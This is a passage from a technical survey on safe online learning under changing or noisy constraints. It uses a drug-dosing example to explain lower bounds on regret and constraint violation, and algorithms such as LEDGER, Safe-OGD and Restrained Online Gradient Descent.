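The same obstacle arises in a forecasting problem from *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, a forecaster announces a probability between 0 and 1/2, and then the outcome is revealed as 0 or 1. The forecaster wants the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome to approach zero. A coin flip decides whether the outcomes are all 0, or 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half.

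If every outcome is 0, the forecasts in the first half should be close to 0. But if the second half is all 1s, each forecast there is too low by at least 1/2, and the forecaster can only offset this by forecasting 1/2 throughout the first half. The two sequences are identical until halfway, so the forecaster can't do both. A short calculation shows that the expected average error is at least 1/8 in absolute value. The outcomes change at most once, so their total variation is at most 1 however long the run is.

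Zhang and colleagues conclude that limiting variation over the whole run is not enough and that local restrictions are needed. In their example, it is enough if 1s make up at most half of every window of H consecutive rounds, where H is small compared with T. The corresponding restriction for dosing limits how far c_t can move in a single round.

### When the change in each round is limited

If the limit can change by at most δ per round, then in any round t after the first it could be as low as c_{t−1} − δ. A learner that must be certain of safety therefore has to stay at least δ below the previous limit, or give nothing if that limit was below δ.

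If the limit stays at 1 throughout, this adds regret of δ per round, or δ(T − 1) in total. With an allowed failure probability of p, the expected regret is at least (1 − p)δ(T − 1). This bound holds even if one action is safe in every round by a large margin, because the limit in the proof never falls below 1 − δ, and a dose of zero is far below it.

In this example, the learner can do almost as well as the bound allows by always giving c_{t−1} − δ. Its shortfall in round t is then c_t − c_{t−1} + δ, which depends on how the limit moves:

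- If the limit falls by δ, the shortfall is zero.
- If the limit stays the same, the shortfall is δ.
- If the limit rises by δ, the shortfall is 2δ.

A learner can have no regret while the limit is falling as fast as it can, yet have the same regret every round while the limit stays still. Total regret depends on the permitted drift and hardly at all on how much the limit actually drifts. When we add up the shortfalls, the intermediate limits cancel, leaving δ(T − 1) plus the last limit minus the first. This difference is at most 1, however much the limit moved in between.

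The table compares a drift cap with the other assumptions. In all four cases, the learner has seen a limit of 1 in every round so far and must be certain that its action is safe. A cap of 0.0005 per round implies a total variation of at most 0.5 over 1,000 rounds, but knowing the cap helps the learner much more than knowing only the bound on the total.

| What the learner knows | Highest dose it can give | Regret over 1,000 rounds if the limit stays at 1 |
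|---|---|---|
| The limit never changes | 1 | about 0 |
| It changes by at most 0.0005 per round | 0.9995 | about 0.5 |
| It changes by at most 0.5 in total | 0.5 | about 500 |
| It may drop to 0 at any time | 0 | about 1,000 |

If the cap δ is fixed, regret still grows in proportion to T. Regret can be sublinear only if δ shrinks as T grows, and it can stay at the usual order of √T only if δ is of order 1/√T or smaller, or about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. Hamoud and colleagues state that sublinear regret requires the total permitted variation, δT, to grow more slowly than T. They leave lower bounds to future work, but the comparison above proves this requirement.

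One might hope to do better with strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some parabola. In ordinary online learning, such losses can reduce regret from order √T to order log T. But the δT bound survives. Take the loss (x − 2)²/2 in place of −x. Its minimum is at 2, beyond the largest possible dose, so the learner still wants to give as much as it safely can. Staying δ below a limit of c raises the loss by:

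(2 − c + δ)²/2 − (2 − c)²/2 = (2 − c)δ + δ²/2

Since c is at most 1, this is at least δ. Curvature would help if the best unconstrained action were at or below the limit. With a limit of 1 and a loss of (x − 1)²/2, staying δ below the limit adds only δ²/2 to the loss, and with a loss of (x − 0.5)²/2 the learner can give 0.5 and incur no loss. The lower bound of order δT thus applies when the loss is still falling at the limit, as it often is when safety and performance conflict. For strongly convex losses that do not change, Hamoud and colleagues' upper bound is of order √δ·T, which is larger than δT when δ is small.

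If the permitted change varies over time, the same argument applies with a different reserve in each round, and the lower bound becomes the sum of the permitted changes. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach, 2023) assumes changes of order 1/t in round t, as happens when the constraint is a running average of everything so far. If the limit can move by at most 0.1/t, the reserves over 10,000 rounds add up to about 0.9. The assumption therefore keeps the total reserve small, but it is restrictive because late changes have to be tiny. The paper's algorithm is given only the constraints that its action violates, and it allows a violation of order 1/√t in round t.

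### When the limit jumps a few times

Many constraints stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a data centre that switches to a low-power mode when the electricity provider asks. They treat sequences with K such switches as a separate class from slow drift.

Even a learner that knows K can be certain that a positive dose is safe only after all K jumps have happened. Until then, the limit could drop to zero in the next round.

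Suppose the learner gives positive doses and an adversary picks each limit after seeing the dose. The limit starts at 1. Whenever the learner gives a positive dose x_t that the last limit would allow, the adversary lowers the limit to x_t/2, which makes the dose unsafe. A learner that gives at least K positive doses will therefore have at least K unsafe rounds, even though a dose of zero was always safe. If the learner does not randomise, the adversary can work out the learner's doses in advance and fix the whole sequence of limits before the first round.

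In this construction the overshoots get smaller, and they add up to less than 1 if the learner never exceeds the previous limit. The adversary can do more harm by lowering the limit to zero for a single round and then restoring it to 1, which uses two changes each time. Suppose it can do this K times and does so at the first K positive doses. Then the learner either has K unsafe rounds or gives fewer than K positive doses in the whole run. In the second case its total benefit is below K, while the best safe doses would have earned more than T − K, so its dynamic regret exceeds T − 2K. With 1,000 patients and K = 10, the learner either gives ten overdoses or loses more than 980 units of benefit.

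Randomising the dose gives only partial protection. An adversary that knows the algorithm but not its random draws can lower the limit to zero whenever the chance of a positive dose is at least one half. On average, at least half of these drops cause an overdose.

With exact feedback and a known starting limit, K downward jumps need not cause more than K unsafe rounds, because a learner that repeats the previous limit can be unsafe only in a round when the limit falls. Liu and colleagues' algorithm includes a detector for abrupt changes, which can similarly speed up recovery. But the detector finds a jump only after the new constraint has taken effect, so it can't protect the round in which the jump happens. Their guarantee therefore limits the total hard violation but allows individual rounds to be unsafe.

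### Why a quiet past is not enough

A learner that doesn't know the drift cap can't safely estimate it from the largest change so far. After 500 rounds with a constant limit, the data are the same whether the limit will stay constant or drop to zero in round 501. A learner that must be safe under every possible cap has to allow for the largest one. With limits between 0 and 1, that cap is 1, so the learner can give only a dose of zero after any past in which the limit stayed constant.

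Algorithms for changing losses don't need to know the variation in advance. Jadbabaie and colleagues' algorithm measures the changes as they occur and adjusts its step size. If it underestimates them, its regret goes up for a while. Liu and colleagues' algorithm likewise measures how much the constraint has just changed and adapts to the estimated drift, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit total violation. If every round must be safe, however, an underestimate can cause an unsafe round before the learner can correct it.

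A long period without a jump would be evidence of safety if jumps occurred at random at a constant rate, but under an adversary there is no constant rate to estimate. Even with a constant rate, the evidence is weaker than it may seem. A rate of 0.3% per round is still barely compatible with 1,000 rounds without a jump, since it would produce such a period about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in the next 1,000 rounds is about 95%.

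A learner without a known cap can still keep the number of unsafe rounds small. It can guess the cap, stay that far below the last limit, and double the guess each time the limit falls by more than the guess. If the first guess is 0.001 and the true cap is 0.1, seven doublings are enough, so at most seven rounds are unsafe after the first observation.

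## What more is lost when constraint values are noisy?

With exact feedback, the learner finds out afterwards whether its action was safe, but with noisy value feedback it may never find out. If a patient gets a dose of 0.5 and the reading is 0.1, the dose may have exceeded the limit by 0.1, or the limit may have been 0.5 and the measurement wrong by 0.1. Aggarwal proves that in some cases no number of readings is enough to determine whether the action was safe, and that this rules out even a goal much weaker than per-round safety.

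The weaker goal is to keep both regret and hard violation sublinear, so that the average overshoot per round goes to zero. With exact feedback and common feasibility, algorithms can achieve this even when an adversary picks the constraints.

### Two explanations for the same readings

Suppose every reading equals x_t − 0.5 plus or minus 0.1, and a fair coin decides the sign. Two quite different situations produce such readings:

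- In instance A, every patient tolerates exactly 0.5, so g_t(x) = x − 1/2. The measurement has an error of ±0.1.
- In instance B, the measurement is exact but the patients differ. Each patient's limit is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so g_t(x) = x − 1/2 ± 0.1.

The learner's doses follow the same distribution in both instances, whatever algorithm it uses, because the readings do. In A, the learner should give everyone 0.5. In B, the highest dose that is safe for everyone is 0.4, and any higher dose is unsafe with probability at least one half.

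To see how much this costs, let θ be the size of the swing (at most 1/2) and let y = x − 1/2. In A, the regret of dose x against the best safe dose is −y. In B, the learner picks x before the coin decides the limit, so its expected overshoot is

V(y) = ½ max(0, y − θ) + ½ max(0, y + θ).

Aggarwal's proof rests on the identity −y + 2V(y) = max(θ, |y|), which we can check case by case:

- If y is below −θ, nobody receives too much, and −y is more than θ.
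- If y is between −θ and θ, only patients with the lower limit receive too much, by y + θ. The sum is −y + y + θ = θ.
- If y is above θ, everyone receives too much, and the sum is −y + (y − θ) + (y + θ) = y.

The sum is therefore at least θ in every round. Over T rounds, the expected regret in A plus twice the expected hard violation in B is at least θT, so the expected regret or the expected violation must be at least θT/3. With θ = 0.1 and 10,000 patients, this lower bound is about 333.

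The table gives both quantities for a learner that always gives the same dose to these 10,000 patients.

| Dose | Regret in A | Expected hard violation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 500 | 250 |
| 7/15 (about 0.467) | 333 | 333 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 500 |

Varying the dose over time does not help, because the inequality holds in each round separately. Knowing a safe action does not help either, because a dose of zero is safe in both instances, with at least 0.4 to spare. The same is true of knowing the exact gradients of the loss and the constraint, which are identical in A and B.

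Requiring safety in every round makes the loss larger. Suppose the learner must be safe in all rounds with 99% probability in both instances. In B, a dose between 0.4 and 0.6 has an even chance of being unsafe, and a higher dose is certain to be unsafe, so the expected dose in any round can be at most 0.406. In A, the learner then loses at least 0.094 per patient, or 940 over the whole run, although the limit never moves.

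### Why a fixed constraint avoids the problem

Assuming that the constraint is fixed rules out instance B. All fluctuation is then measurement noise, which averages out, and the learner can safely approach a dose of 0.5.

This is why the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues can be safe in every round when the constraint is fixed, but only on average when a new constraint is drawn at random each round. The learner treats the fluctuation in constraint values as noise in both cases, but in the second case the constraint itself is changing.

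Hamoud and colleagues assume the opposite, that the learner observes each constraint exactly, so all fluctuation is real change in the constraint. Under either assumption, the learner knows in advance how to divide the fluctuation between noise and real change. It could not have learned this from single readings.

Stradi and colleagues measure violation by the positive part of the average constraint. The average constraint is x − 1/2 in both instances, so the division doesn't affect their measure. By this measure, a dose of 0.5 causes no violation in B, even though half of the patients receive too much. Their bounds grow with the total distance between each round's average constraint and a fixed reference, and this distance is zero in both instances.

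The learner could also distinguish A from B by taking two independent readings for each patient, which would disagree half of the time in A and never in B. After 20 patients without a disagreement, A would be very unlikely, since the chance of this in A is about one in a million.

Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy (2020) prove in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* that two readings of the same value, with independent errors, determine both the distribution of the values and that of the noise, up to a constant shift. Assuming that the noise averages zero determines the shift. The result requires extreme values to be rarer than under a normal distribution, which is always true of limits between 0 and 1. But if both readings come from the same badly calibrated device, their errors are not independent, and the error they share cannot be distinguished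 from a property of the patient.

### When the learner knows the noise distribution

A learner that knows the noise distribution can tell A from B, but Aggarwal proves a second bound for a learner that knows the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

In this setting, g_t(x) = x − 1/2 + ζ_t, where the shifts ζ_t are independent draws from a distribution the learner doesn't know. A dose is safe for everyone only if it is at most 1/2 minus the largest possible shift. The learner can quickly estimate the mean shift by averaging the readings, but the largest shift is much harder to find, because a reading that suggests a very low limit may come from a vulnerable patient or from a large measurement error.

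Aggarwal's proof uses pairs of shift distributions that have different largest values but share many moments. The k-th moment is the average of the shift's k-th power. One of these pairs, scaled so that the largest shift is 0.1, gives the following two groups of patients.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 0.411 or 0.589, half each | 0.4 (39%), 0.5 (21%) or 0.6 (39%) |
| Mean limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
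| Standard deviation | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Highest dose safe for everyone | 0.411 | 0.4 |

The first three moments are equal, but the fourth differs. A single exact reading would tell the groups apart. But with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, Aggarwal's inequalities imply that even with 90,000 readings, no test can identify the right group with probability above 75% if both are equally likely at the start.

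Over those 90,000 patients, the larger of the regret in P and the hard violations in P and Q is therefore at least about 90. That is only 0.001 per patient, so this pair does far less harm than A and B.

*Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (2018) illustrates the same effect with two distributions that share six moments and become nearly indistinguishable after Gaussian smoothing. In *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (2018), Brunel, Klusowski and Yang estimate the largest value of a distribution by taking the largest of n noisy readings and subtracting σ√(2 log n), roughly the largest error to expect. A refined version has an error of order 1/√(log n) if the distribution has enough probability near its upper end and its shape there is known. Going from a thousand readings to a million reduces this error by only about 30%, whereas the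 error of an average would fall by 97%.

Aggarwal constructs a suitable pair for any number of equal moments. In each distribution, the largest shift has a probability of at least one third, so the difficulty is not that vulnerable patients are rare. Matching more moments keeps the pair indistinguishable at larger shifts, but it also brings the two largest values closer together. With 2ν − 1 equal moments, the larger of regret and hard violation grows at least like T^(1 − 1/(4ν)), which is T^(3/4) for ν = 1 and T^(7/8) for ν = 2. Letting ν increase slowly with T gives a lower bound of order

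min(σ, 1) · T · (log log T / log T)².

Therefore, no algorithm can keep both quantities below a constant times √T, T^0.99, or any other power of T with an exponent below 1. The bound does not rule out growth such as T/log T, where the average per round still goes to zero, but more slowly. Aggarwal gives no algorithm that achieves such a rate.

The bound describes growth over very long runs and is weak for ordinary ones. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 patients, the general formula gives less than 1. Aggarwal's method gives about 8 when applied to the simplest pair, in which the limit is either always 0.5 or 0.5 ± 0.0064. Even 8 is far below the 333 for a learner that doesn't know the noise distribution, so calibrating the measuring device in advance could be very valuable.

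The shape of the noise matters too. If the learner knows that errors never exceed 0.1 and reads a limit as 0.25, it can conclude that the limit is at most 0.35. Extreme readings can then reveal the largest shift, and Aggarwal notes that the proof would therefore fail if the tails of the Gaussian noise were cut off.

### How much depends on free jumps

Both bounds allow the limit to jump in every round. In instance B, it moves by 0.2 about half the time. A drift cap below 0.2 would exclude this instance. With a sufficiently small cap, the learner could average readings from neighbouring rounds, because the limit would be nearly the same in each.

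Whether free jumps are realistic depends on the application. They are plausible if each round brings a new patient, but much less so if all rounds involve one patient whose tolerance changes over weeks.

The bounds are also worst-case results, so they show that every learner does badly on some instance, not that it does badly on a typical one. For example, a learner that always chooses 0.5 has no regret and no violation if A is true. However, the bad instances do not require an adversary that reacts to the learner. In B, independent coin flips fix all the limits before the first round, and for each learner some sequence of limits is at least as bad as the average.

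The learner can also guarantee per-round safety if it knows that the limit never falls below 0.4. It can give every patient 0.4, but if A is true, it loses 0.1 per patient forever.

### What survives is a budget

Noise does much less damage when safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, because the errors largely cancel in a sum. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the sum of the readings typically differs from the sum of the true values by about 10.

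Adding up only the positive parts of the readings overstates the total violation. If the dose is exactly at the limit, the positive part of a Gaussian reading averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.04, so 10,000 such rounds would give a sum of about 400 without any violation.

This bias makes it hard to adapt methods designed for exact feedback. Yu and colleagues' algorithm tracks a signed balance of constraint values, and they bound hard violation by adding only the positive parts instead. With noisy readings, the sum of positive parts would keep growing even if every dose were safe.

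Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, therefore keeps a signed balance Q, which starts at zero and estimates how much the learner has recently overspent. Each round runs as follows:

1. The algorithm computes a penalty weight w = α(e^(αQ) − 1), where α is a small constant of order √(log T / T).
2. It plays its current action and receives noisy readings of the constraint value and of the gradients of the loss and the constraint.
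3. It moves the action against the loss gradient plus w times the constraint gradient, and projects the result back onto the known action set.
4. It limits the value reading to the range from −1/α to 1/α, adds it to Q and subtracts a small correction. If Q is now negative, it resets Q to zero.

In dosing, the loss gradient is −1 and the constraint gradient is 1, so the dose rises when w is below 1 and falls when it is above 1.

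The reset matches the definition of budget violation. Without it, a long period of low doses would build up a surplus that could hide later overspending. But noise can also push the balance below zero, and each reset then discards part of a random error. This is harmless with the exponential formula, because the weight is zero at a zero balance and grows only gradually.

Limiting the size of the readings prevents one huge error from dominating the exponential, so the noise needs only bounded variance. The correction makes up for the errors this limit introduces and for the smaller steps the algorithm takes as the weights grow.

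LEDGER has expected regret of order √T against the best fixed action that is safe in every round, and expected budget violation of order √(T log T). It needs common feasibility but no safety margin, and the guarantee holds even if the adversary reacts to the current action.

The two measures of violation differ greatly in instance B, where a constant dose of 0.5 for 10,000 patients has an expected hard violation of 500 but an expected budget violation of only about 12. In instance A, the same dose causes no violation of either kind. The learner can control the budget violation without knowing which instance is true.

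### Why the logarithm is necessary

Without noise, both regret and budget violation can be of order √T when the number of dimensions is fixed. With Gaussian noise, Aggarwal proves that an extra factor of √(log T) is unavoidable, even if the constraint never changes.

The proof again compares two instances. In one, the constraint function is ρ(x − 1), so every dose is safe and the best dose is 1. In the other, it is ρx, so only a dose of zero is safe. Both gradients are ρ, so after subtracting ρx_t from each reading, the learner has to decide whether what remains has mean −ρ or 0.

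If ρ is only a few times σ/√T, the whole run provides barely enough data to tell whether every dose is safe or only zero is. To keep its regret at √T, the learner can give up only a fraction 1/√T of the possible benefit when every dose is safe. It must therefore be very sure before it lowers the dose, which requires a difference of about √(log T) standard errors. If only zero is safe, the constraint violation that accumulates in the meantime reaches order σ√(T log T).

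More precisely, suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R and budget violation of at most B, with B no larger than T/2. Then

R ≥ (T/4) · exp(−4B² / (σ²T)).

With a million rounds and σ = 0.1, limiting the budget violation to 50 raises the regret bound to about 92,000. Allowing a violation of 100 lowers the bound to about 4,600. To guarantee a regret of √T, or 1,000, the algorithm must allow a violation of at least 117. If the allowed violation B is a fixed multiple of √T, regret grows in proportion to T.

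The logarithm comes from not knowing the constraint's constant offset, which is −ρ in one instance and 0 in the other. It does not come from checking every stretch of rounds, because the same result holds for the final total violation.

### Where a budget is enough

For a refillable reserve, such as a battery or a credit line, LEDGER's bound on expected budget violation also bounds the expected capacity needed. Operators of these systems often know consumption only from imprecise meters or sampled estimates, and LEDGER can handle this kind of feedback.

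However, the proved reserve is large. For an action set of width 1, gradients of at most 1 and σ = 1, Aggarwal calculates that the bound beats the trivial one, which assumes a full violation in every round, only after about 12,600 rounds. It is 38% of the trivial bound at 100,000 rounds and 13% at a million. These figures describe only what the theorem guarantees, and LEDGER may do much better in practice.

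Budgets are unsuitable when each violation does harm that earlier caution cannot undo. Hamoud and colleagues give the examples of running a red light, endangering pedestrians and driving too close to another car. Overdoses are another example. With Aggarwal's settings for 100,000 rounds, LEDGER would start to lower the dose only when its balance exceeded about 2,100, which is equivalent to giving the full dose to 2,100 patients who could tolerate none of it.

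## Which changes in the constraint do no harm to per-round safety?

The impossibility proofs above compare two constraint sequences that look identical to the learner until it has acted. They do not apply if the learner can tell the sequences apart before acting, or if no possible change can make a safe action unsafe. In these cases, the learner can satisfy the constraint in every round even if it changes by large amounts each time.

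### When the learner can see the cause of the change

Suppose heavier patients tolerate more of the drug. The limit is c_t = θu_t, where u_t is the patient's weight on a scale from 0 to 1 and θ is an unknown constant. The learner sees u_t before choosing the dose. Even if an adversary doubles or halves the limit from one patient to the next, every reading still gives information about θ. If past readings place θ between 0.7 and 0.9, a dose of 0.35 is safe for a patient with u_t = 0.5, and a dose of 0.7 is safe for one with u_t = 1.

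Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this result, in which the unknown function belongs to a known class and an adversary picks the context and the loss in every round. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A regression method predicts the constraint value at each action the learner takes. Any method will do if its total squared error has a known bound R that holds with high probability.
2. The learner keeps every function in the class whose total squared distance from these predictions is at most R. With high probability, the true function is one of them.
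3. For the current context, the learner forms a pessimistic set of actions that are safe under all the remaining functions, and an optimistic set of actions that are safe under at least one.
4. An online learning algorithm proposes an action from the optimistic set. The learner converts it into an action from the pessimistic set and plays that.

Optimistically Safe OCO has the same structure, but here the functions need not be linear. The difficulty lies in the conversion, because scaling an action down does not work for every class of functions. Sridharan and Yoo measure this difficulty by

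V_t(κ) = (extra loss from the conversion) − κ · (remaining uncertainty at the action played).

The extra loss is the largest that any permitted loss function could cause, and the uncertainty is the largest disagreement between the remaining functions. The number κ sets how much extra loss the learner accepts per unit of uncertainty. A cautious action is therefore acceptable if it is almost as good as the optimistic one or if it is informative. For any κ, with high probability, all actions are safe and the regret is at most

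Σ V_t(κ) + κW + (regret of the online learning algorithm) + a term of order √T,

where W = min over α of [αT + 20·R·E(α)/α] bounds the total uncertainty over the run. E(α) is the eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions and contexts at each of which some functions still differ by more than α, although they nearly agree on everything earlier in the sequence. For linear functions in d dimensions, both R and E(α) are of order d, ignoring logarithms. Setting α to about d/√T then makes W of order d√T.

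In the example, the optimistic dose for a patient with u_t = 0.5 is 0.45 and the pessimistic dose is 0.35, so caution lowers the dose by 0.1. The possible constraint values at this dose also span 0.1. These two amounts are equal for every weight, so V_t(1) is zero. An adversary can pick a patient about whom the learner is very uncertain, but the reading from that patient reduces the uncertainty.

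The best κ is known only in hindsight. Sridharan and Yoo suggest trying about log √T candidate values with a bandit algorithm, which adds regret of order √(T log T). For general classes, they prove that suitable algorithms exist but do not give a practical one. For linear losses and linear constraints without contexts, they give an explicit algorithm. It uses the same scaling step as Optimistically Safe OCO and has regret of order (d/b)√T, ignoring logarithms, where b is the radius of the initial safe set.

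### When safe actions teach too little

A constraint can be easy to learn from arbitrary actions and still be impossible to learn from safe ones. Sridharan and Yoo give a linear example in which only the zero action is known to be safe. Its constraint value is zero under every function in the class, so the learner gains no information from playing it and can never safely play anything else. This happens even though the eluder dimension is small and good regression methods exist. If limiting the signed sum of constraint values were enough, the learner could play the optimistic actions directly, without the conversion.

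A lower bound for problems with a fixed loss function and no contexts confirms that the conversion matters. Suppose that, for some κ, the long-run average of V_t(κ) stays above zero whatever conversion the learner uses. Then no algorithm that is safe in every round can have sublinear regret. The proof uses a set of safe actions that the learner cannot leave, because even knowing the constraint exactly inside the set would not let it certify any action outside. Every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least a fixed amount.

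A drug that causes no toxicity up to some threshold and severe toxicity above it would create such a trap, because every safe dose would give the same reading. The constraint x ≤ c_t avoids the trap because a reading at any dose gives information about the limit. The lower bound is asymptotic and does not cover changing contexts, so it does not show how close the upper bound is to the best possible bound for a run of fixed length.

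The choice of benchmark also matters when contexts change. Sridharan and Yoo compare the learner with the best fixed action that is safe in every context. If θ is 0.8 and one patient has u_t = 0.1, that benchmark is a dose of 0.08 for everyone. The benchmark is more useful if the learner instead chooses a dose per unit of weight. That dose has the same limit, θ, for every patient, so the constraint no longer changes.

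Dragazis and Pacchiano use a more demanding benchmark that adapts the dose to each patient. Their learner divides each toxicity reading by the known effect of the dose, which leaves a noisy estimate of that patient's sensitivity. Since the sensitivity depends on the patient's record through d fixed numbers, the learner can use ordinary linear regression. Its regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if an adversary picks the patients.

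### Limited violation from point estimates

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) also allows an adversary to pick the contexts, but it guarantees less. The learner chooses among K actions and uses regression to estimate the loss and cost of each. It scores each action by its estimated loss plus μ times its estimated cost, then picks an action at random, with lower probabilities for higher scores. In each round, μ is the smallest weight that brings the estimated average cost of this random choice within the budget, up to a cap of 2/G, where G is a safety margin that must exist in every context.

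The regret is of order √(KTR)/G, where R again bounds the total squared error of the estimates. The total violation, in which safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones, is of order √(KTR). With K = 5 possible doses, T = 10,000 patients and R = 10, the total violation is about 700, ignoring constants.

Some violation remains because the learner compares the budget with its best estimate of the cost, which may be too low, rather than with the highest plausible cost. The guarantee also covers only the average cost of the random choice. If the only available doses are 0 and 1 and the patient tolerates 0.5, giving each dose with probability one half counts as no violation, although half of such patients receive twice what they tolerate.

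Pandit and colleagues point out that methods with zero violation rely on a known safe action and on confidence sets for a linear cost model, which a general regression method does not provide. Sridharan and Yoo construct a confidence set from a general regression method, but they also need initial safe actions, and their learner must search through all the remaining functions in every round.

In simulations with a quadrotor and a heated building, Pandit and colleagues' algorithm had 6 to 9 times less violation than two methods that adjust the penalty according to past overspending. On the quadrotor, it settled within 1,000 episodes, while the other methods took about 10,000. These simulations used a budget that had to hold only on average over the contexts, so they did not test the guarantee for individual contexts.

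### When the record leaves out a cause

All of these results require the context to contain everything that shifts the limit systematically. Suppose 1,000 patients with identical records tolerate a dose of 0.6. Then all new patients start taking another, unrecorded medicine that lowers the limit to 0.5. After 100 of these patients, the average of all the limits is still 0.59. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, subtracting three standard errors gives a dose of 0.58, which is too high by 0.08.

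If the record did mention the medicine, the first patient taking it would get a lower dose. No earlier reading would show the medicine's effect, so some of the remaining functions would include a large effect, and the pessimistic set would shrink.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's reserve covers unobserved physiological factors only if they average out to zero, so it does not cover the unrecorded medicine, which shifts the limit in the same direction for every new patient.

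### When the learner knows the safe set before acting

The learner does not need to know why the constraint changes if it knows the new safe set before it acts. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Zhou and Tzoumas, 2023) considers a robot exposed to unpredictable disturbances such as wind. The learner knows how the robot responds to its controls, which limits apply at the next step and how strong the disturbance can be. From this it computes the set of controller settings that keep the robot within its limits under every possible disturbance. The paper's algorithm, Safe-OGD, adjusts the previous setting in the direction that would have reduced the last loss, then projects the result onto the new set.

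The dynamic regret is of order √T · (1 + C_T + S_T). C_T is the total distance that the benchmark's settings move over the run. S_T measures how much the safe sets move, as the sum of the distances between the same point's projections onto each set and the next. The bound grows more slowly than T only if C_T and S_T both grow more slowly than √T. Zhou and Tzoumas expect S_T to be small when a controller updates many times per second, since the safe set then changes little between updates.

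A learner that knows each round's safe set can stay safe, but it can still lose reward because the set moves. Suppose the dose limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. The learner sees each limit in advance but learns only after each dose whether a higher one would have been better. With a step size of 0.01, Safe-OGD gives 0.2 to a patient who tolerates 0.2, raises the dose to 0.21 for the next patient, who tolerates 0.8, and then has to return to 0.2. No patient's dose exceeds the limit, but every second patient loses 0.59, for a total of 2,950 over 10,000 patients. A learner that knew in advance that higher doses are better would give each patient the full limit and lose nothing.

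In Zhou and Tzoumas's quadrotor simulations, every method tested stayed within the limits. Safe-OGD had an average total loss of 142, compared with 94 and 56 for two controllers that planned ten steps ahead, but it ran about 9 times faster than the first and 114 times faster than the second. It also had a lower average loss than both controllers when they planned only one or five steps ahead.

Safe-OGD assumes that a safe setting exists at every step. Whether one exists may depend on the learner's earlier decisions. For example, a vehicle at a permitted distance from a wall may be moving too fast to stop. Zhou and Tzoumas describe a standard remedy, which requires knowing the limits several steps ahead and having a backup controller that can keep the system safe.

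The same problem arises in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, where a controller divides airtime among sensors so that no sensor's data becomes older than its deadline. If a sensor's data has age A and the sensor gets a fraction s of a full refresh, the new age is 1 + (1 − s)A. If the age and the deadline are both 5, s must be at least 0.2. If a poor channel makes airtime half as effective, the sensor needs 40% of it. Three such sensors would need 120%, so no allocation would meet all the deadlines.

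As long as a feasible allocation exists in each time slot, the algorithm meets every deadline in the model. Its static regret is of order √T if some fixed allocation is feasible throughout. Otherwise, it has a dynamic regret bound of order √T · (1 + P_T), where P_T is the distance the benchmark moves. In simulations with four sensors, it missed no deadlines, while four other methods missed them in 1.65% to 64% of slots. But when the channel loses packets at random, the guarantee covers only the expected age, and the actual data can still be too old.

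The protection also depends on timely measurements. Suppose a laboratory measures each patient's limit but reports it one patient late. If the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, a learner that gives the full reported limit will give 0.8 to every patient who tolerates 0.2. The late report is no better than exact feedback after acting, so the earlier impossibility results apply. If the limit can change by at most δ per round, a learner using a reading that is k rounds old must stay kδ below it to be safe. The age-of-information algorithm handles an imprecise channel measurement similarly, using only allocations that would work under every channel state within the error range.

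### When the constraint can only loosen

If the limit on the dose never falls, the learner does not need to see it in advance. With exact feedback, it can give each patient the previous patient's limit, which is always safe without a reserve or a drift cap. Its loss in each round is c_t − c_{t−1}, and these differences add up to the total rise in the limit. Apart from the first round, the regret is therefore at most 1, however long the run is and however suddenly the limit rises.

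With several drugs and a curved constraint, the learner cannot work out the whole safe set from one reading. Hutchinson and Alizadeh, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, study this case under the following assumptions:

- Every action that is safe in one round remains safe in all later rounds.
- The learner knows one action that is safe from the start.
- The curvature of each constraint function lies between two known positive numbers, M and L.
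- After each action x_t, the learner sees the exact value and gradient of the next round's constraint function at x_t.

The value and gradient at x_t, together with bounds on the curvature, give an optimistic and a pessimistic set. For example, let g_t(x) = x² − c_t², so the limit is still c_t but toxicity rises with the square of the dose. The curvature is 2, but the learner knows only that it lies between 1 and 4. If the last dose was 0.3 and the new limit is 0.5, the learner observes a value of −0.16 and a gradient of 0.6. The pessimistic set assumes a curvature of 4 and allows doses up to 0.47, while the optimistic set assumes a curvature of 1 and allows doses up to 0.52.

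The algorithm, Restrained Online Gradient Descent, updates an optimistic action with ordinary gradient steps within the optimistic set. It moves the action it plays as far towards the optimistic one as the pessimistic set allows. Each move covers at least a fraction M/L of the distance, so the two actions stay close. The proof requires the last action to be safe under the constraint the learner has just observed, and a loosening constraint guarantees this.

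The dynamic regret is of order √(T(P_T + 1)), where P_T is the total distance the best safe action moves. The learner has to know P_T in advance to set its step size. For a fixed constraint, the static regret bound is L/M times that of ordinary gradient descent with a known constraint. A linear constraint has no curvature, so M would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh leave open whether the learner needs to observe the next round's constraint. When the safe sets grow, their proof also works if the learner observes the current round's constraint instead. An action in the pessimistic set for round t is safe in round t and therefore also in round t+1. The optimistic set still contains the best action of round t, which is all the regret calculation requires.

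Loosening also makes old noisy readings less dangerous. Suppose the limit rises from 0 to 1 by 0.001 per round, and the learner averages all the readings and subtracts three standard errors. After 1,000 readings, it gives a dose of about 0.49 to a patient who tolerates 1. The average lags behind the limit as it did when the limit was falling, but now the lag makes the dose too low. The learner stays safe unless the random error exceeds the three standard errors, but over the run it loses slightly more than half the possible benefit.

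A change that raises the upper limit can still make a safe dose unsafe if it also raises the lower limit. For example, when the safe range widens from 0.1–0.3 to 0.2–0.5, a dose of 0.15 is no longer safe.

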